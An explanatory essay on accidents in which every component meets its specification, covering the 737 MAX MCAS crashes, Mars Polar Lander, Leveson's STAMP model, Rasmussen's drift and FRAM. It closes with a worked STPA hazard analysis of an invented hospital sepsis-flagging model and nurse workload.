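In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both accidents began with a faulty sensor reading, so they do not belong with the first three.

The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had new software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the sensor it was using gave readings far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Pushing the nose down would have been the right response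 if the angle had really been high. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise when MCAS activated wrongly and switch off the motor that moved the tail.

Lion Air's sensor was plainly defective. A repair shop had set up the second-hand replacement wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high. But the same aircraft had flown the evening before with the same sensor and software, and MCAS had pushed its nose down then too. That crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and they switched the motor back on.

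Whether failure or interaction explains more depends on which flights or aircraft we compare. We would point to the sensors to explain why these two flights crashed, out of all the MAX's flights, but to MCAS to explain why the MAX had two such crashes in its first two years when the previous 737 did not. Sensors of this kind had also failed on older 737s, where a bad reading could set off false warnings but could not make the aircraft dive repeatedly. Comparing the MAX with the previous 737 is more useful to a designer because, as at the batch reactor, better sensors would only make the problem rarer. Consistent with this, Boeing revised MCAS to compare both sensors, stay off if they disagree, and act only once for each high reading.

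The rest of the aircraft did not work entirely as designed. Boeing had meant every MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display. The warning component therefore did not meet its requirements, although nobody can say whether a working warning would have saved either flight.

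Thomas describes a smaller accident with the same structure. In 2008 a tyre on a Learjet 60 exploded during take-off in South Carolina, and the pilots tried to stop. The explosion had damaged the sensors that showed the aircraft was on the ground, so the software kept the thrust reversers closed and increased forward thrust. Four people died. Thomas again writes "exactly as designed" on the slide. This is true of the computer, but the accident began with a burst tyre, and better tyres would have prevented it.

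### Is a wrong requirement itself a failure?

A sceptic can say that the design failed in every one of these accidents. Ordinary English allows this use of "failed", and accident investigators use the word in a similar way. In January 2013 a battery cell in a parked Boeing 787 short-circuited and caught fire. Thomas explains that one computer was supposed to vent any smoke out of the aircraft, while another was supposed to shut down electronics when a battery drained too quickly. The second computer shut down the one that controlled the venting, and smoke got into the cabin. Both computers had met their requirements, but the American investigators blamed "Boeing's failure to incorporate design requirements" that would have limited the effects of a short circuit, and the regulator's failure to notice.

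So the dispute is partly about what counts as a failure, and Leveson's side cannot win it just by choosing a definition. Hardly any accident happens without a failure if design errors count, but several do if only departures from a specification count. The practical question is which kind of checking would have found the problem.

Mars Polar Lander had a second software flaw, in which the program did not meet a sound requirement. If the main radio receiver broke during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to the spare after a period without commands. But it would not start timing that period until a command had arrived after landing, and a broken receiver could not deliver one. Testers could have found this flaw by comparing the program with its requirements, for example by simulating a broken receiver. The same comparison would not have revealed the touchdown flaw, because the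 relevant sentence was missing from that software's requirements document. Both flaws can fairly be called "design failures", but the term hides this difference.

The sceptic's point is stronger when people broke the rules of their own process. On the lander project, someone dropped a requirement, a key engineer missed a review, and nobody repeated a test known to be faulty. A manager can treat these as ordinary failures and try to make them rarer. The 787 problem is harder to describe this way. Thomas says that Boeing's engineers diligently followed every standard process, that the regulator checked this, and that both still missed the problem. Calling this a failure adds blame afterwards but would not have helped the engineers see what to do differently.

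### Are such accidents becoming more common?

Leveson writes that accidents in which every component works as designed are growing in number and importance. Thomas has a chart in which their share grows between the 1970s and today, but gives no figures. Rising and Leveson (2018) say in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* that most modern launch accidents have come from design errors or other causes unrelated to component reliability. They support this with four examples, which are too few to establish a claim about most accidents.

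The examples are also mixed. The table lists their four and Mars Climate Orbiter, which Hatanaka's *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems* analyses alongside two of the four.

| Loss or mishap | What happened | Did something depart from its specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Guidance software reused from Ariane 4 shut down both the main unit and its backup | Apparently not; the specification suited the older rocket |
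| Delta III, 1998 | The guidance system kept correcting a harmless roll until the steering fluid ran out | Apparently not |
| Titan IV/Centaur, 1999 | An engineer typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 | Yes |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Ground software supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones | Yes; the specification required metric |
| Ariane 5, 2018 | A wrong value for the launch direction put satellites into the wrong orbit | Depends on whether the value was part of the specification |

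Worn-out hardware caused none of these accidents, but at most three support the claim that every part met its requirements. Anyone counting such accidents would have to decide in each case whether every part did, and two honest people could get quite different totals.

Some counts exist, but they don't measure how many accidents happen without component failure. Both Leveson and Thomas cite Robyn Lutz, a software researcher at JPL, who in the early 1990s studied software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She found that the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from wrong or missing requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Simple coding mistakes were a minor cause. This is good evidence about where dangerous software errors come from, but testers found these errors before launch, so they were not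 accidents, and two spacecraft are too few to show a trend.

*Out of Control* (1995), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, drew on 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It traced 44% of them mainly to an inadequate specification, and only 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and covers only one period.

Interaction accidents can become a larger share of all accidents without becoming more frequent. Suppose an industry has 90 accidents a decade from component failures and 10 from interactions. If better parts cut the component-failure accidents to 10 and the interaction accidents stay at 10, the share from interactions rises from 10% to 50%. Rising and Leveson say that efforts to eliminate the old electrical and mechanical failures in launch vehicles have succeeded, which would have the same effect.

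The number of accidents with little or no component failure may well have grown too. Far more machines now contain software that can override a pilot or close a valve, and each new function can conflict with the others. This is a reasonable judgement from people who have read many accident reports. To test it, someone would have to classify all the accidents in one industry over several decades by a fixed definition of failure, then divide the count in each class by the number of flights or operating hours.

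## What does the systems-theoretic accident model say instead?

At Moerdijk, at Warsaw and probably on Mars, the controls worked as specified, but each system violated a condition it needed to meet to be safe. Gas must have a way out, an aircraft on a runway must be able to brake, and a lander's engines must run until a leg touches the ground. Leveson calls such conditions safety constraints, and in 2004 she built an accident model on them called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system do not enforce its safety constraints well enough. This can happen because a part broke or because the controls were wrong from the start.

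### Safety as an emergent property

The model borrows from systems theory, which researchers developed in the 1930s and 1940s for things that are hard to understand by taking them apart. Studying parts separately works well when they behave the same way alone as they do together. Statistics work well for a gas, because its molecules are so numerous and alike that averages describe them. Leveson says neither approach suits software and most complex engineered systems, because they are too intricate to study part by part and too organised to describe with averages.

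In systems theory, an emergent property belongs to the whole and has no meaning for a part on its own. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height. They miss if one climbs and the other descends, but they may collide if both climb or both descend. So whether climbing is safe for one aircraft depends on what the other does. An engineer can still test the reliability of each aircraft separately, for example by checking that it climbs when its pilot pulls back on the controls.

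Anyone who knows what both aircraft will do can work out whether they will miss each other. So although Leveson calls such properties "emergent" and "irreducible", the example shows only that the answer depends on both aircraft. This matters later for judging how much her argument proves.

A designer can enforce a constraint passively or actively. To protect people from a dangerous electrical outlet passively, the designer can run its circuit through the door that covers it, so that opening the door cuts the power. The active version needs a sensor to detect the open door, a computer to interpret the signal and a switch to cut the power, and all three must work before somebody touches the outlet. Active controls are more flexible and can work over long distances, but they leave more room for design errors. The batch reactor's designers relied on a computer to keep the catalyst valve from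 opening while the water valve was shut, although they could have used a mechanical interlock.

### What a controller needs

In STAMP, a controller is anyone or anything that keeps a process within limits, such as a pilot, a program or a government agency. Leveson takes four conditions for successful control from the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby. An accident can follow when any of them is missing:

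- **A goal.** At Moerdijk, the designers gave the level protection the goal of keeping liquid out of the flare, but not the goal of letting gas escape.
- **A means of acting.** The pilots at Warsaw knew that they were on the runway and wanted to stop, but they could not override the software that kept the reversers shut.
- **A model of the process.** The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed that the bow doors were shut when he left harbour.
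- **Observation of the process.** At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had gone out. (Leveson describes this the other way round, with a valve that had not opened.)

STAMP relies most on the third condition. A process model contains the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that the controller must maintain. A thermostat needs little more than the room temperature, the desired temperature and a rule for when to turn on the heating, while an air traffic controller needs a far larger model. The term "process model" covers both a person's beliefs and the values stored in a program. When Leveson writes that the Mars Polar Lander software "thought" it had landed, she means that it held a wrong value.

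A process model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing or misread. On the flight to Cali, the cockpit display left out beacons behind the aircraft, so the crew could not easily see that they had already passed the one they were looking for. On the first Ariane 5, the guidance unit sent an error message, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist.

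Delays can also make a model misleading. Suppose a reactor's temperature is rising by *r* degrees a minute. The thermometer lags by *a* minutes, the cooling valve takes *b* minutes to open, and the cooling takes another *c* minutes to have an effect. To stay below its limit, the controller must act when the reading is still at least

*r* × (*a* + *b* + *c*)

degrees below it. If the temperature rises by 2°C a minute and the delays are 1, 0.5 and 4 minutes, the margin is 11°C. A controller that waits until the reading is 5°C below the limit will be too late, even if every instrument is working to specification.

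A controller with a wrong model can cause harm in four ways. It can omit a command needed for safety, give an unsafe command, give a suitable command too early or too late, or apply a command for too long or too briefly. STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, uses these four cases as a checklist. Leveson adds that a correct command may also fail because the equipment or people receiving it do not carry it out.

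### When two controllers conflict

In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after their pilots received conflicting advice from an air traffic controller on the ground and from TCAS, an on-board system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. One crew followed TCAS, the other followed the controller, and both aircraft descended. According to Leveson, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller, but the crews had no shared rule about which to obey.

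Leveson, drawing on the psychologist Jacques Leplat, says such conflicts arise in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process, as happened over Germany, and in boundary areas, where they control neighbouring processes and it is unclear who is responsible for what lies between them. At one steelworks, a signal that told transport workers about the state of the blast furnace stopped working. The transport and blast furnace departments each waited for the other to repair it, and accidents there were frequent.

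Leplat also cited a steel industry study in which 67% of the technical incidents that damaged equipment occurred in areas where several groups worked together, although these were only a small part of all the areas. This suggests that shared control is risky, but these areas may also be dangerous for other reasons, such as heavier traffic or hotter materials.

### From the machine to the regulator

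STAMP arranges controllers in levels. A computer may control a valve, with an operator supervising the computer, a manager supervising the operator, and a company, a regulator and a legislature above them. Commands go down as laws, policies, procedures and settings, and feedback comes up as measurements, problem reports, audits and accident reports. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer needs to tell airlines what it assumed in its safety analysis about how they would fly the aircraft.

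The four conditions apply at every level. The manager of an oil refinery needs an up-to-date idea of how well the staff have maintained the safety equipment. A water utility in Ontario can measure the chlorine left in its water to get a quick indication of contamination, while testing samples for bacteria is more accurate but slower. Delays are usually longer at higher levels. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, estimated that American regulators need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and the technology may have changed by then.

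Leveson's longest example is the loss of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 15 April 1994. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot them down by mistake and killed all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and the identification and radio equipment was apparently working. The control structure had several gaps:

- The fighters used newer radios that resisted jamming, and the helicopters' older radios could not receive them. The fighter pilots had a list of aircraft types that required the older radio mode, but the list left out Black Hawks.
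- On the radar aircraft that was supposed to oversee the area, one officer thought she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area to the north thought she was tracking aircraft there too.
- An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights, while an Air Force base controlled everything else in that airspace. Their nearest common commander was several levels above both.

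The investigation identified 130 factors. The military court-martialled only one person, the senior director on the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him. Several of these people's decisions were arguably failures, but replacing any one person would have left most of the gaps in place.

### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

A control structure that works when a plant opens may not work ten years later. Rasmussen explained why by describing work as limited by three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, the staff have too much work if they cross the second, and the work is no longer acceptably safe if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

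This can happen without anyone deciding to take a large risk. People try small variations in how they do their work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of gas molecules, and they keep the variations that save time or money. Before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, people in separate departments and companies had made decisions about the ship's design, passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and working patterns. These decisions all contributed to the danger, but each person could see only a small part of the result.

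Extra safeguards can make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a task creates a danger once a day, and three independent safeguards each fail to catch it 1% of the time. All three will fail together once in a million days on average. If the staff save a little time each day by skipping one safeguard, the accident rate rises a hundredfold, to once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. They still have about a 69% chance of going ten years without an accident.

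Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns help, but only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it.

His evidence came mainly from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. This is a weak basis for estimating how often drift leads to an accident, because the sample leaves out companies that faced the same pressure but never had a disaster. The mechanism is still plausible, and a company can look for drift by checking whether its staff still use each safeguard.

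STAMP borrows Rasmussen's levels of control, his view of safety as a control problem and his concern with drift. Its safety constraints mark the limits within which people and organisations can safely adapt. Leveson notes that a later version of Rasmussen's model, developed with Inge Svedung, still describes accidents as chains of events and concentrates on operations. She describes the machinery in terms of control as well, gives more attention to how engineers develop a system, and classifies the ways control can go wrong.

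### Hollnagel's functional resonance

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, introduced a different model in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004) in which accidents can also happen without a failure. He later developed it into the functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM. Hollnagel observes that people constantly adjust their work to the time, information and equipment they have. These adjustments usually make things go well, but occasionally the ordinary variations in several activities reinforce one another and produce an accident. He called this reinforcement functional resonance.

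An analyst using FRAM describes what people and machines do as a set of functions. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the preconditions for starting it, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. The analyst links the functions by matching the output of one to an aspect of another. For a ferry, the output of "close the bow doors" is a precondition for "leave harbour". The analyst then asks how each function normally varies and where the variations could combine.

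For example, suppose a ferry's crew has 36 minutes for three jobs, and each takes 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution and vary independently, the crew overruns on about 4% of departures. Now suppose the three times rise and fall together, because a busy day slows every job equally. Each job still varies as much as before, so an inspector who timed each one separately would see no change, but the crew overruns on about 16% of departures. These overruns are dangerous if the captain leaves on time without checking the doors.

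FRAM differs from STAMP mainly in that the analyst starts by describing how the work normally gets done, rather than by deciding what the system must never do and then looking for gaps in control. FRAM is therefore useful where experienced people depart from the written procedure for good reasons. But the basic method does not specify how much variation is too much, so the analyst must get that limit from elsewhere.

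### The argument for STAMP

Leveson does not set out her case as a formal argument, but it can be put this way:

1. A system is safe only if it keeps its safety constraints.
2. Whether it keeps them depends partly on how its components affect one another and their surroundings.
3. Checking a component against its specification does not reveal dangerous interactions that the specification leaves out.
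4. The specifications of some real systems leave out such interactions.
5. So a system can be unsafe even though every component has passed its checks.

The conclusion is only that checking each component is not enough. The car ferries in Washington state already establish this, because the anti-theft devices and the ship all worked and the cars were still stuck. Defenders of traditional methods can accept this without giving up fault trees or reliability tests.

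In her 2011 book, Leveson writes that engineers cannot assess the safety of a component in isolation. She sometimes seems to draw the stronger conclusion that they cannot establish a system's safety component by component at all. That conclusion needs the further premise that component specifications can never capture all the interactions that matter, and computer scientists have a good reason to doubt that premise.

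### Can engineers prove safety one component at a time?

In compositional verification, engineers prove properties of each component separately, then combine the results into a proof about the whole system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a "divide and conquer" approach that suits projects split among large teams. The proofs often rely on contracts, which specify what a component guarantees about its output, given certain assumptions about its input.

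*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives a precise version. The expression ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A must also have property P. For two components, the standard rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" means that no assumption is needed, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. Engineers prove that M₁ is safe if A holds and then that M₂ makes A hold, so they never have to analyse the two together.

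Contracts can also handle feedback, which Leveson says analysis by parts must assume is absent. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) uses a tool in which a component must meet its guarantees as long as its assumptions have always held. It gives the example of two components that each assume positive inputs and guarantee positive outputs. If they feed each other, each guarantee relies on the other, but the reasoning isn't circular as long as each output depends only on earlier inputs. If the first inputs are positive, so are the first outputs, which makes the next inputs positive, and so on at every step.

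The strong claim is false if taken literally, because engineers can prove a system safe from separate proofs about its parts when the contracts are complete and the components meet them.

Leveson's defenders can reply that accidents happen where the contracts are incomplete. In a small example from *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), one component provably keeps a system consistent if no "resource manager" ever aborts, an assumption the paper makes only for demonstration. The proof is valid, but it does not guarantee consistency in a system where a resource manager does abort.

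This reply works for the Mars Polar Lander accident but not for the one at Moerdijk. For the lander, let P be "the engines run until a leg is on the ground" and let A be "no sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row before landing". The touchdown software would satisfy ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. But the 1997 leg test had already shown that the sensors did not satisfy A, so engineers who wrote the contract and compared it with the test would have found the flaw. At Moerdijk, the contract would have assumed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. No other component could guarantee this, because it was a matter of chemistry, but Shell believed it. The proof would therefore have succeeded without ruling out an explosion.

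Somebody also has to choose P. A team verifying the anti-theft device would probably have proved that it disabled a car that moved with its engine off, because the designers wanted it to do that. They would have had to think about ferries to see that this property was the problem.

Leveson's own method resembles the use of contracts. For the batch reactor, she starts with a temperature limit and derives from it the software's rule about which valve to open first. A programmer can then check the software against that rule. A more defensible version of the strong claim is therefore that engineers cannot get the right contracts by looking at components one at a time. They need to look at the whole system and its surroundings first, and can then do much of the remaining work component by component.

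### Can the model be wrong?

STAMP has a different weakness as a scientific theory, since it is hard to imagine an accident that would not fit it. In her book, Leveson lists the ways control can be inadequate and writes that at least one of them "must have occurred" if there was an accident. The list covers commands that were missing, unsafe, badly timed or not carried out, and the controllers can include managers, regulators and legislators. A sceptic could say that "inadequate control" just means whatever came before a loss.

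This is largely correct, but it applies to other accident models too. An investigator can describe any accident as a chain of events, and find a hole in some layer of defence after any disaster. These models work more like a doctor's checklist than like a prediction. A checklist can help the doctor notice an illness or waste the doctor's time, but it can't be true or false. Leveson's 2004 paper makes a suitably modest claim, that systems theory is "a useful way to analyze accidents".

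Her early evidence for its usefulness is thin. She and her colleagues applied STAMP to the helicopter shootdown, the loss of a satellite and an outbreak of *E. coli* from a Canadian town's water supply. She reports that their analyses were more complete than the official accident reports. But she calls these trials informal, and the model's developers carried them out already knowing the outcomes. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily better, since a regulator with 130 factors still has to decide which to fix first.

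Some of Leveson's more specific claims are testable. For example, she says component interaction accidents most often come from a mismatch between a controller's process model and the real process. Researchers could check this by classifying a large set of accidents, provided they first agreed what counts as a mismatch. Otherwise, they could attribute every accident to a designer's wrong idea of the system and count that as a mismatch.

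Researchers could also test whether the model is useful by having two teams study the same design and write down the dangers they find before any accident happens. One team would use a method based on STAMP, and the other would use fault trees or HAZOP. If the STAMP team found no more real dangers for the same effort, engineers would have little reason to prefer its method.

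## How is a hazard analysis done with this model?

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis based on STAMP, into four steps. The analyst decides which losses and hazards to prevent, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could cause a hazard, and works out why each might occur.

An invented hospital can show how the steps work. It has 500 patients a day, and 10 of them have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly without treatment. The hospital has bought a learned model that reads each patient's measurements and laboratory results and flags the patients who may have sepsis. Nurses examine the flagged patients and call a physician if they agree. The hospital has a specification for each part:

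- The model must have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves unflagged.
- The nurses must spend 12 minutes on each review, and they have 8 nurse-hours a day for the job.

Suppose the model and the nurses meet these specifications every day, and a nurse who reviews a patient with sepsis always recognises it.

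### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The stakeholders begin by naming the losses they will not accept. The hospital might choose two:

- L1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm.
- L2: The hospital loses nurses through overwork.

The analyst then looks for states of the whole system that could lead to these losses:

- H1: A patient with sepsis goes untreated for more than three hours (L1).
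- H2: A patient without sepsis receives treatment for it (L1).
- H3: The search for sepsis takes up nursing time that other patients urgently need (L1, L2).

The three-hour limit, like the hospital, is invented. In a real analysis, the physicians would set the limit, and the analyst would write "to be determined" until they did.

"The model misses a patient" is a possible cause of H1, not a hazard. An analyst who put it on this list could easily overlook other causes, such as a nurse who never sees the flag. Leveson and Thomas also leave the word "unsafe" out of hazard descriptions, because "the patient receives unsafe care" doesn't specify what to prevent. They suggest combining some hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

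The analyst writes the safety constraints by restating each hazard as a requirement that rules it out. H1 becomes "a patient with sepsis must receive treatment within three hours". A further constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if a patient with sepsis has gone three hours without treatment, the staff must find out and start treatment at once.

### Step 2: the control structure

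The control structure for the hospital has the patient at the bottom and these controllers above:

- Hospital management decides how many nurse-hours go to reviews. It also sets the model's threshold, the risk score above which the model flags a patient. It receives staffing costs and complaints.
- The vendor supplies the model and its new versions, and receives reports of technical faults.
- The physician orders tests and treatment, and receives calls from the nurses and results from the laboratory.
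- The nurse examines flagged patients, then calls the physician or dismisses the flag. The nurse receives the list of flags and can see the patient and the chart.
- The laboratory carries out the tests and sends the results to the physician and the model.
- The model adds patients to the nurses' list, using their measurements and laboratory results.

Analysts could disagree about whether the model controls the nurse, because a nurse can dismiss a flag. Leveson and Thomas say that control does not imply obedience, and that labeling the flag wrongly as control or feedback usually does little damage. An analyst who treats the flag as feedback will skip it in step 3, but should consider it in step 4 when looking for missing or late feedback.

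To check the feedback, the analyst works out what each controller needs to know to carry out its responsibilities, then looks for a source of that information. Management is responsible for giving the nurses enough time, so it needs to know how many flags the model raises and how many the nurses review. It receives neither number, and neither does the vendor, whose next version could change the number of flags. The analyst can find this gap before doing any arithmetic.

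### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now asks when each command could cause a hazard. The table's four columns are the four ways this can happen in STPA, and each cell gives a context in which the hazard could follow.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags a patient | The patient has sepsis (H1) | The patient does not have sepsis, and the nurses already have too many flags (H1, H3) | The signs of sepsis appeared more than an hour ago (H1) | The flag disappears before a nurse has seen the patient (H1) |
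| Nurse reviews a flagged patient | The patient has sepsis (H1) | Another patient needs urgent help (H3) | The flag has waited for more than an hour (H1) | The nurse stops before checking the latest blood results (H1) |
| Physician orders antibiotics | The patient has sepsis (H1) | The patient does not have sepsis (H2) | The nurse called more than an hour ago (H1) | The course continues after tests have ruled out sepsis (H2) |
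| Management assigns nurse-hours to reviews | The flags need more time than the nurses have (H1) | The hours come from a ward that is short of nurses (H3) | The flags have been piling up for days (H1) | The extra hours end while there are still too many flags (H1) |
| Vendor installs a new version | The old version cannot read a new kind of laboratory result (H1) | The new version raises more flags than the nurses can review (H1, H3) | The hospital has not yet tested the new version (H1, H3) | Not applicable |

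The first entry for the nurse, written out in full, is "the nurse does not review a flagged patient when the patient has sepsis". The context has to be what is actually true, not what the nurse believes. "The nurse thinks the patient is well" is a possible cause of the missed review, so it belongs in step 4.

An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because analysts using STPA assume the worst case. A physician doing the ward round might notice the sepsis without a flag, but might also miss it. The analysts can then turn each entry into a requirement, such as "a nurse must review every flagged patient who has sepsis".

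Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a command is either given or not, and if it is given, its content, timing or duration can be wrong. A command for the wrong amount counts as "given". The analyst therefore always has a column for an unsafe command, but may still fail to think of the context that makes it unsafe.

### A systematic search for contexts

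Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, proposed a way to search for these contexts. He writes a hazardous control action as

(S, T, CA, C)

where S is the controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and C is the context. T has only two values, "provided" and "not provided", and Thomas deals with timing in extra columns. A context is a set of conditions, each of which gives a value to one variable, such as "train motion: stopped". The variables come from the hazards. A computer can list every combination of controller, type, action and context, and the engineers then delete the harmless ones.

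Thomas's example is a controller for train doors. The train is either moving or stopped, in an emergency or not, and at a platform or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts for the command to open the doors. He reduces them to four rows, because opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous whatever the other two values are, and position doesn't matter if the train has stopped in an emergency.

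The list also reveals conflicts, such as whether to open the doors when a moving train is on fire. Thomas counts opening them as hazardous even then, on the assumption that passengers can escape into the next carriage. The train must therefore be designed to let them do so.

The same method works for a nurse's decision to review a patient. The table covers all eight combinations of three variables.

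| Does the patient have sepsis? | Has the model flagged the patient? | Do the nurses have time for every flag? | Is a review hazardous? | Is it hazardous not to review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Either | No | Yes |
| No | Either | Yes | No | No |
| No | Either | No | Yes | No |

An analyst could easily overlook two of these results. First, a patient with sepsis and no flag still needs a review, so the hospital cannot rely on the flags alone. Second, reviewing a patient without sepsis is harmless when nurses have time for every flag but hazardous when they don't, because it may displace a review that a patient with sepsis needs. Nurses cannot know in advance which flagged patients have sepsis, so telling them to choose better will not solve the problem.

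Thomas says the computer's list includes all the actual hazardous control actions, so engineers only have to remove entries, but this is true only for the variables they have supplied. The variable for nursing time came from H3. An analyst who had listed only H1 and H2 might have left it out, and the computer's list would then have looked complete but lacked the context that matters most here.

Adding more variables for safety soon makes the list unmanageable. Ten variables with two values each give 1,024 contexts, or 2,048 entries to check for a single command.

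### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might not have its effect. Take the nurse who does not review a flagged patient with sepsis. The nurse may not have seen the flag, may not trust it, or may be too busy. To check the last explanation, the analyst has to work out how many flags there are:

- The model flags 80% of the 10 patients with sepsis, which gives 8 true flags.
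- It also flags 10% of the other 490 patients, which gives 49 false flags.
- Reviewing all 57 flags would take 684 minutes, or 11.4 hours.
- The nurses have 480 minutes, which is enough for 40 reviews.

If the nurses take the flags in random order, each flag has a 40 in 57 chance of being reviewed. On average, they reach 8 × 40/57, or about 5.6, of the 10 patients with sepsis. The model misses 2 patients, and another 2.4 are flagged but not reviewed. If one of those flagged patients dies, the death is a component interaction accident, because the model and the nurses have both met their specifications.

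The analyst listed the missed review in step 3 and found its cause in step 4. The problem could last for years because, as step 2 showed, the people who set the staffing and the threshold never learn how many flags go unreviewed. But STPA does not require the analyst to multiply the number of flags by the minutes each review takes. An analyst who wrote only "nurse too busy" would not have noticed that the nurse is too busy even on an ordinary day.

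Carrying the unreviewed flags over to the next day would not help, because the list would grow by 17 flags a day and reach 119 after a week. A new flag at the end of that list would wait about three days for review, and the limit for treatment is three hours.

If the model raises *V* true flags and *F* false ones, and the nurses can do *C* reviews, the number of patients with sepsis they reach is

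*V* × min(1, *C* / (*V* + *F*))

The table uses this formula to compare some changes. The sensitivities and specificities at the other thresholds are invented too.

| Design | Flags a day | Reviews a day | Patients with sepsis reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 40 | 5.6 |
| Lower threshold (sensitivity 90%, specificity 80%) | 107 | 40 | 3.4 |
| Higher threshold (sensitivity 70%, specificity 95%) | 31.5 | 31.5 | 7.0 |
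| Original threshold, 11.4 nurse-hours | 57 | 57 | 8.0 |

Lowering the threshold raises the model's sensitivity but makes the hospital worse at detecting sepsis. Even if the model had perfect sensitivity, only 6.8 patients would reach a nurse if its specificity stayed at 90%. A hospital that chose between models by sensitivity alone could easily buy the wrong one.

Staffing for the average day is not enough either. If the model's errors are independent from patient to patient, it will raise more than 68 flags on just under one day in 20. To review every flag on 95% of days, the hospital needs about 13.6 nurse-hours a day. It could instead shorten each review to 8.4 minutes and fit 57 reviews into the present 8 hours. This would reach more patients than now as long as the quicker reviews still recognised more than 70% of the sepsis cases.

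Leveson and Thomas look for scenarios in four places: the controller, the feedback it receives, the path its commands take, and the process it controls. The next table has examples of each, with a requirement for every scenario.

| Place | Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The flags take 11.4 hours to review and the nurses have 8, so they never see some patients with sepsis | Management must provide time for every flag on 95% of days, or set a threshold that produces fewer flags |
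| Controller | The nurses take flags in random order, so patients with low scores displace those with high ones | The list must put the highest scores first |
| Feedback | Management leaves the staffing unchanged because no report shows the unreviewed flags | The software must send a named manager the number of unreviewed flags every day |
| Feedback | The vendor does not know how many reviews the nurses can do, and its new version raises 107 flags a day | The vendor must agree the expected number of flags with the hospital before installing a new version |
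| Feedback | A laboratory result arrives four hours late, and the model scores the patient on old values | The software must mark a score as out of date when a result is overdue |
| Path of the command | The nurse calls a physician who has gone home, and nobody answers | The call must go to another physician after ten minutes |
| Controlled process | The physician orders antibiotics, but the patient's drip has come loose | A nurse must confirm that the patient has received the first dose |

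Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes on their own, such as "late result" or "busy nurse". The danger often comes from a combination of causes, which such a list doesn't show. For example, a late result matters much less if the nurse can see that it is late.

The requirements also leave the hospital to choose between raising the threshold and keeping it while adding staff. The second option would reach one more patient with sepsis a day, but it would take 11.4 nurse-hours instead of 6.3. STPA can identify this choice, but it cannot determine what the extra five hours of nursing would be worth on another ward.

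### Where the analyst still has to judge

Two competent analysts could follow these steps and get different results, for example because they drew the system's boundary in different places. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. If the hospital's analyst leaves out management, a requirement about workload can be assigned only to the nurses, and the likely recommendation is that they work faster. If the analyst leaves out the vendor, they may never consider how a new version would affect the number of flags.

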